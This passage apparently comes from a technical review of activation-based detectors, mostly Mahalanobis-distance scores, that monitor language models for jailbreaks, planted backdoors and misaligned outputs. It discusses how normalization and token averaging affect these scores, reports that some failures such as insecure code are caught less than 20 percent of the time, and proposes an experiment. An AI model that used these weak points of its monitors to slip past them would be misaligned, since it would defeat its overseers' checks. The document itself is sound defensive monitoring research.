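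The Mahalanobis distance is the more common choice. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) fits a mean and a covariance to each layer's activations on trusted data, and also tries a version limited to the top principal components. *TrajGuard* (2026) looks for jailbreaks while the model generates its answer. In each of eight selected layers, it reduces the activation to its principal components and computes the distances to a benign and a malicious Gaussian. It shrinks the covariances of both Gaussians towards a simpler form for numerical stability. Both the reduction and the shrinkage make the score depend on whether the activation is taken before or after normalization, since a gain can change which components are largest.

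Averaging over tokens can make a distance score depend on prompt length. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) averages the token vectors from the second-to-last layer and computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearer of two class means, one for safe prompts and one for unsafe ones. Suppose the model has an attention sink at the first token, whose vector is nearly the same for every prompt and has sixteen times the norm of the others. In a prompt of n tokens, the first token adds a vector of norm 16/n to the average, in units of an ordinary token's norm. This is 0.8 for 20 tokens and 0.08 for 200, so the detector could flag a prompt because of its length. Normalizing every token before averaging would reduce these figures to 0.05 and 0.005. Normalizing only the average would not solve the problem, because the first token would already have changed the average's direction.

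A detector can also avoid averaging. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), a failure detector for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, fits a separate Mahalanobis distance at each token position and takes the largest. Its developers found that treating positions separately improved detection. Each distance then compares activations only with others from the same position, so an unusual but constant norm at one position does not inflate the distance.

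*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* also reduces the role of the norm, by scoring the change between layers. In a pre-norm model, this cancels any constant massive activation that earlier layers added to the residual stream. The clearest signs of misbehaviour appeared in coordinates that normally vary little, which the method's distance weights most heavily. The layers that showed backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model) most clearly varied by model family, from the middle layers in Llama-3 to the late layers in Gemma-2.

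Distance scores have so far helped only moderately on language models. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combined guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, with a Mahalanobis detector on their activations and a perplexity detector. Adding both detectors raised the average detection rate for misaligned outputs by 7 percentage points and helped on all but one test set. Every method caught less than 20 percent of some kinds of failure, such as insecure code. The Mahalanobis detector helped most on datasets whose activations lay far from the axis between safe and unsafe text.

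No one seems to have directly compared raw and normalized activations in language models yet, as Müller and Hein did for images. The effect of normalization is hard to predict from the spread of the norms, because the same spread can arise in two ways. Suppose the norm at the last prompt token varies by 8 percent, as is typical of Llama models, and d = 4,096. If the whole deviation from the mean grows by 8 percent, the squared Mahalanobis distance rises by about 680, more than seven times its standard deviation under a Gaussian, so normalization would matter greatly. If instead only the component along one shared direction varies, normalization would hardly matter, because the fitted covariance accounts for that variation and a change of one standard deviation adds about 1.

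The experiment would compare the false-positive rates of the same detector fitted separately to the raw and the normalized activations, using the same prompts and a single token position. It would take little extra computation, because a pre-norm model already computes the normalized vectors. Adding a separate two-sided score for the raw norm would show whether normalization had discarded useful information.
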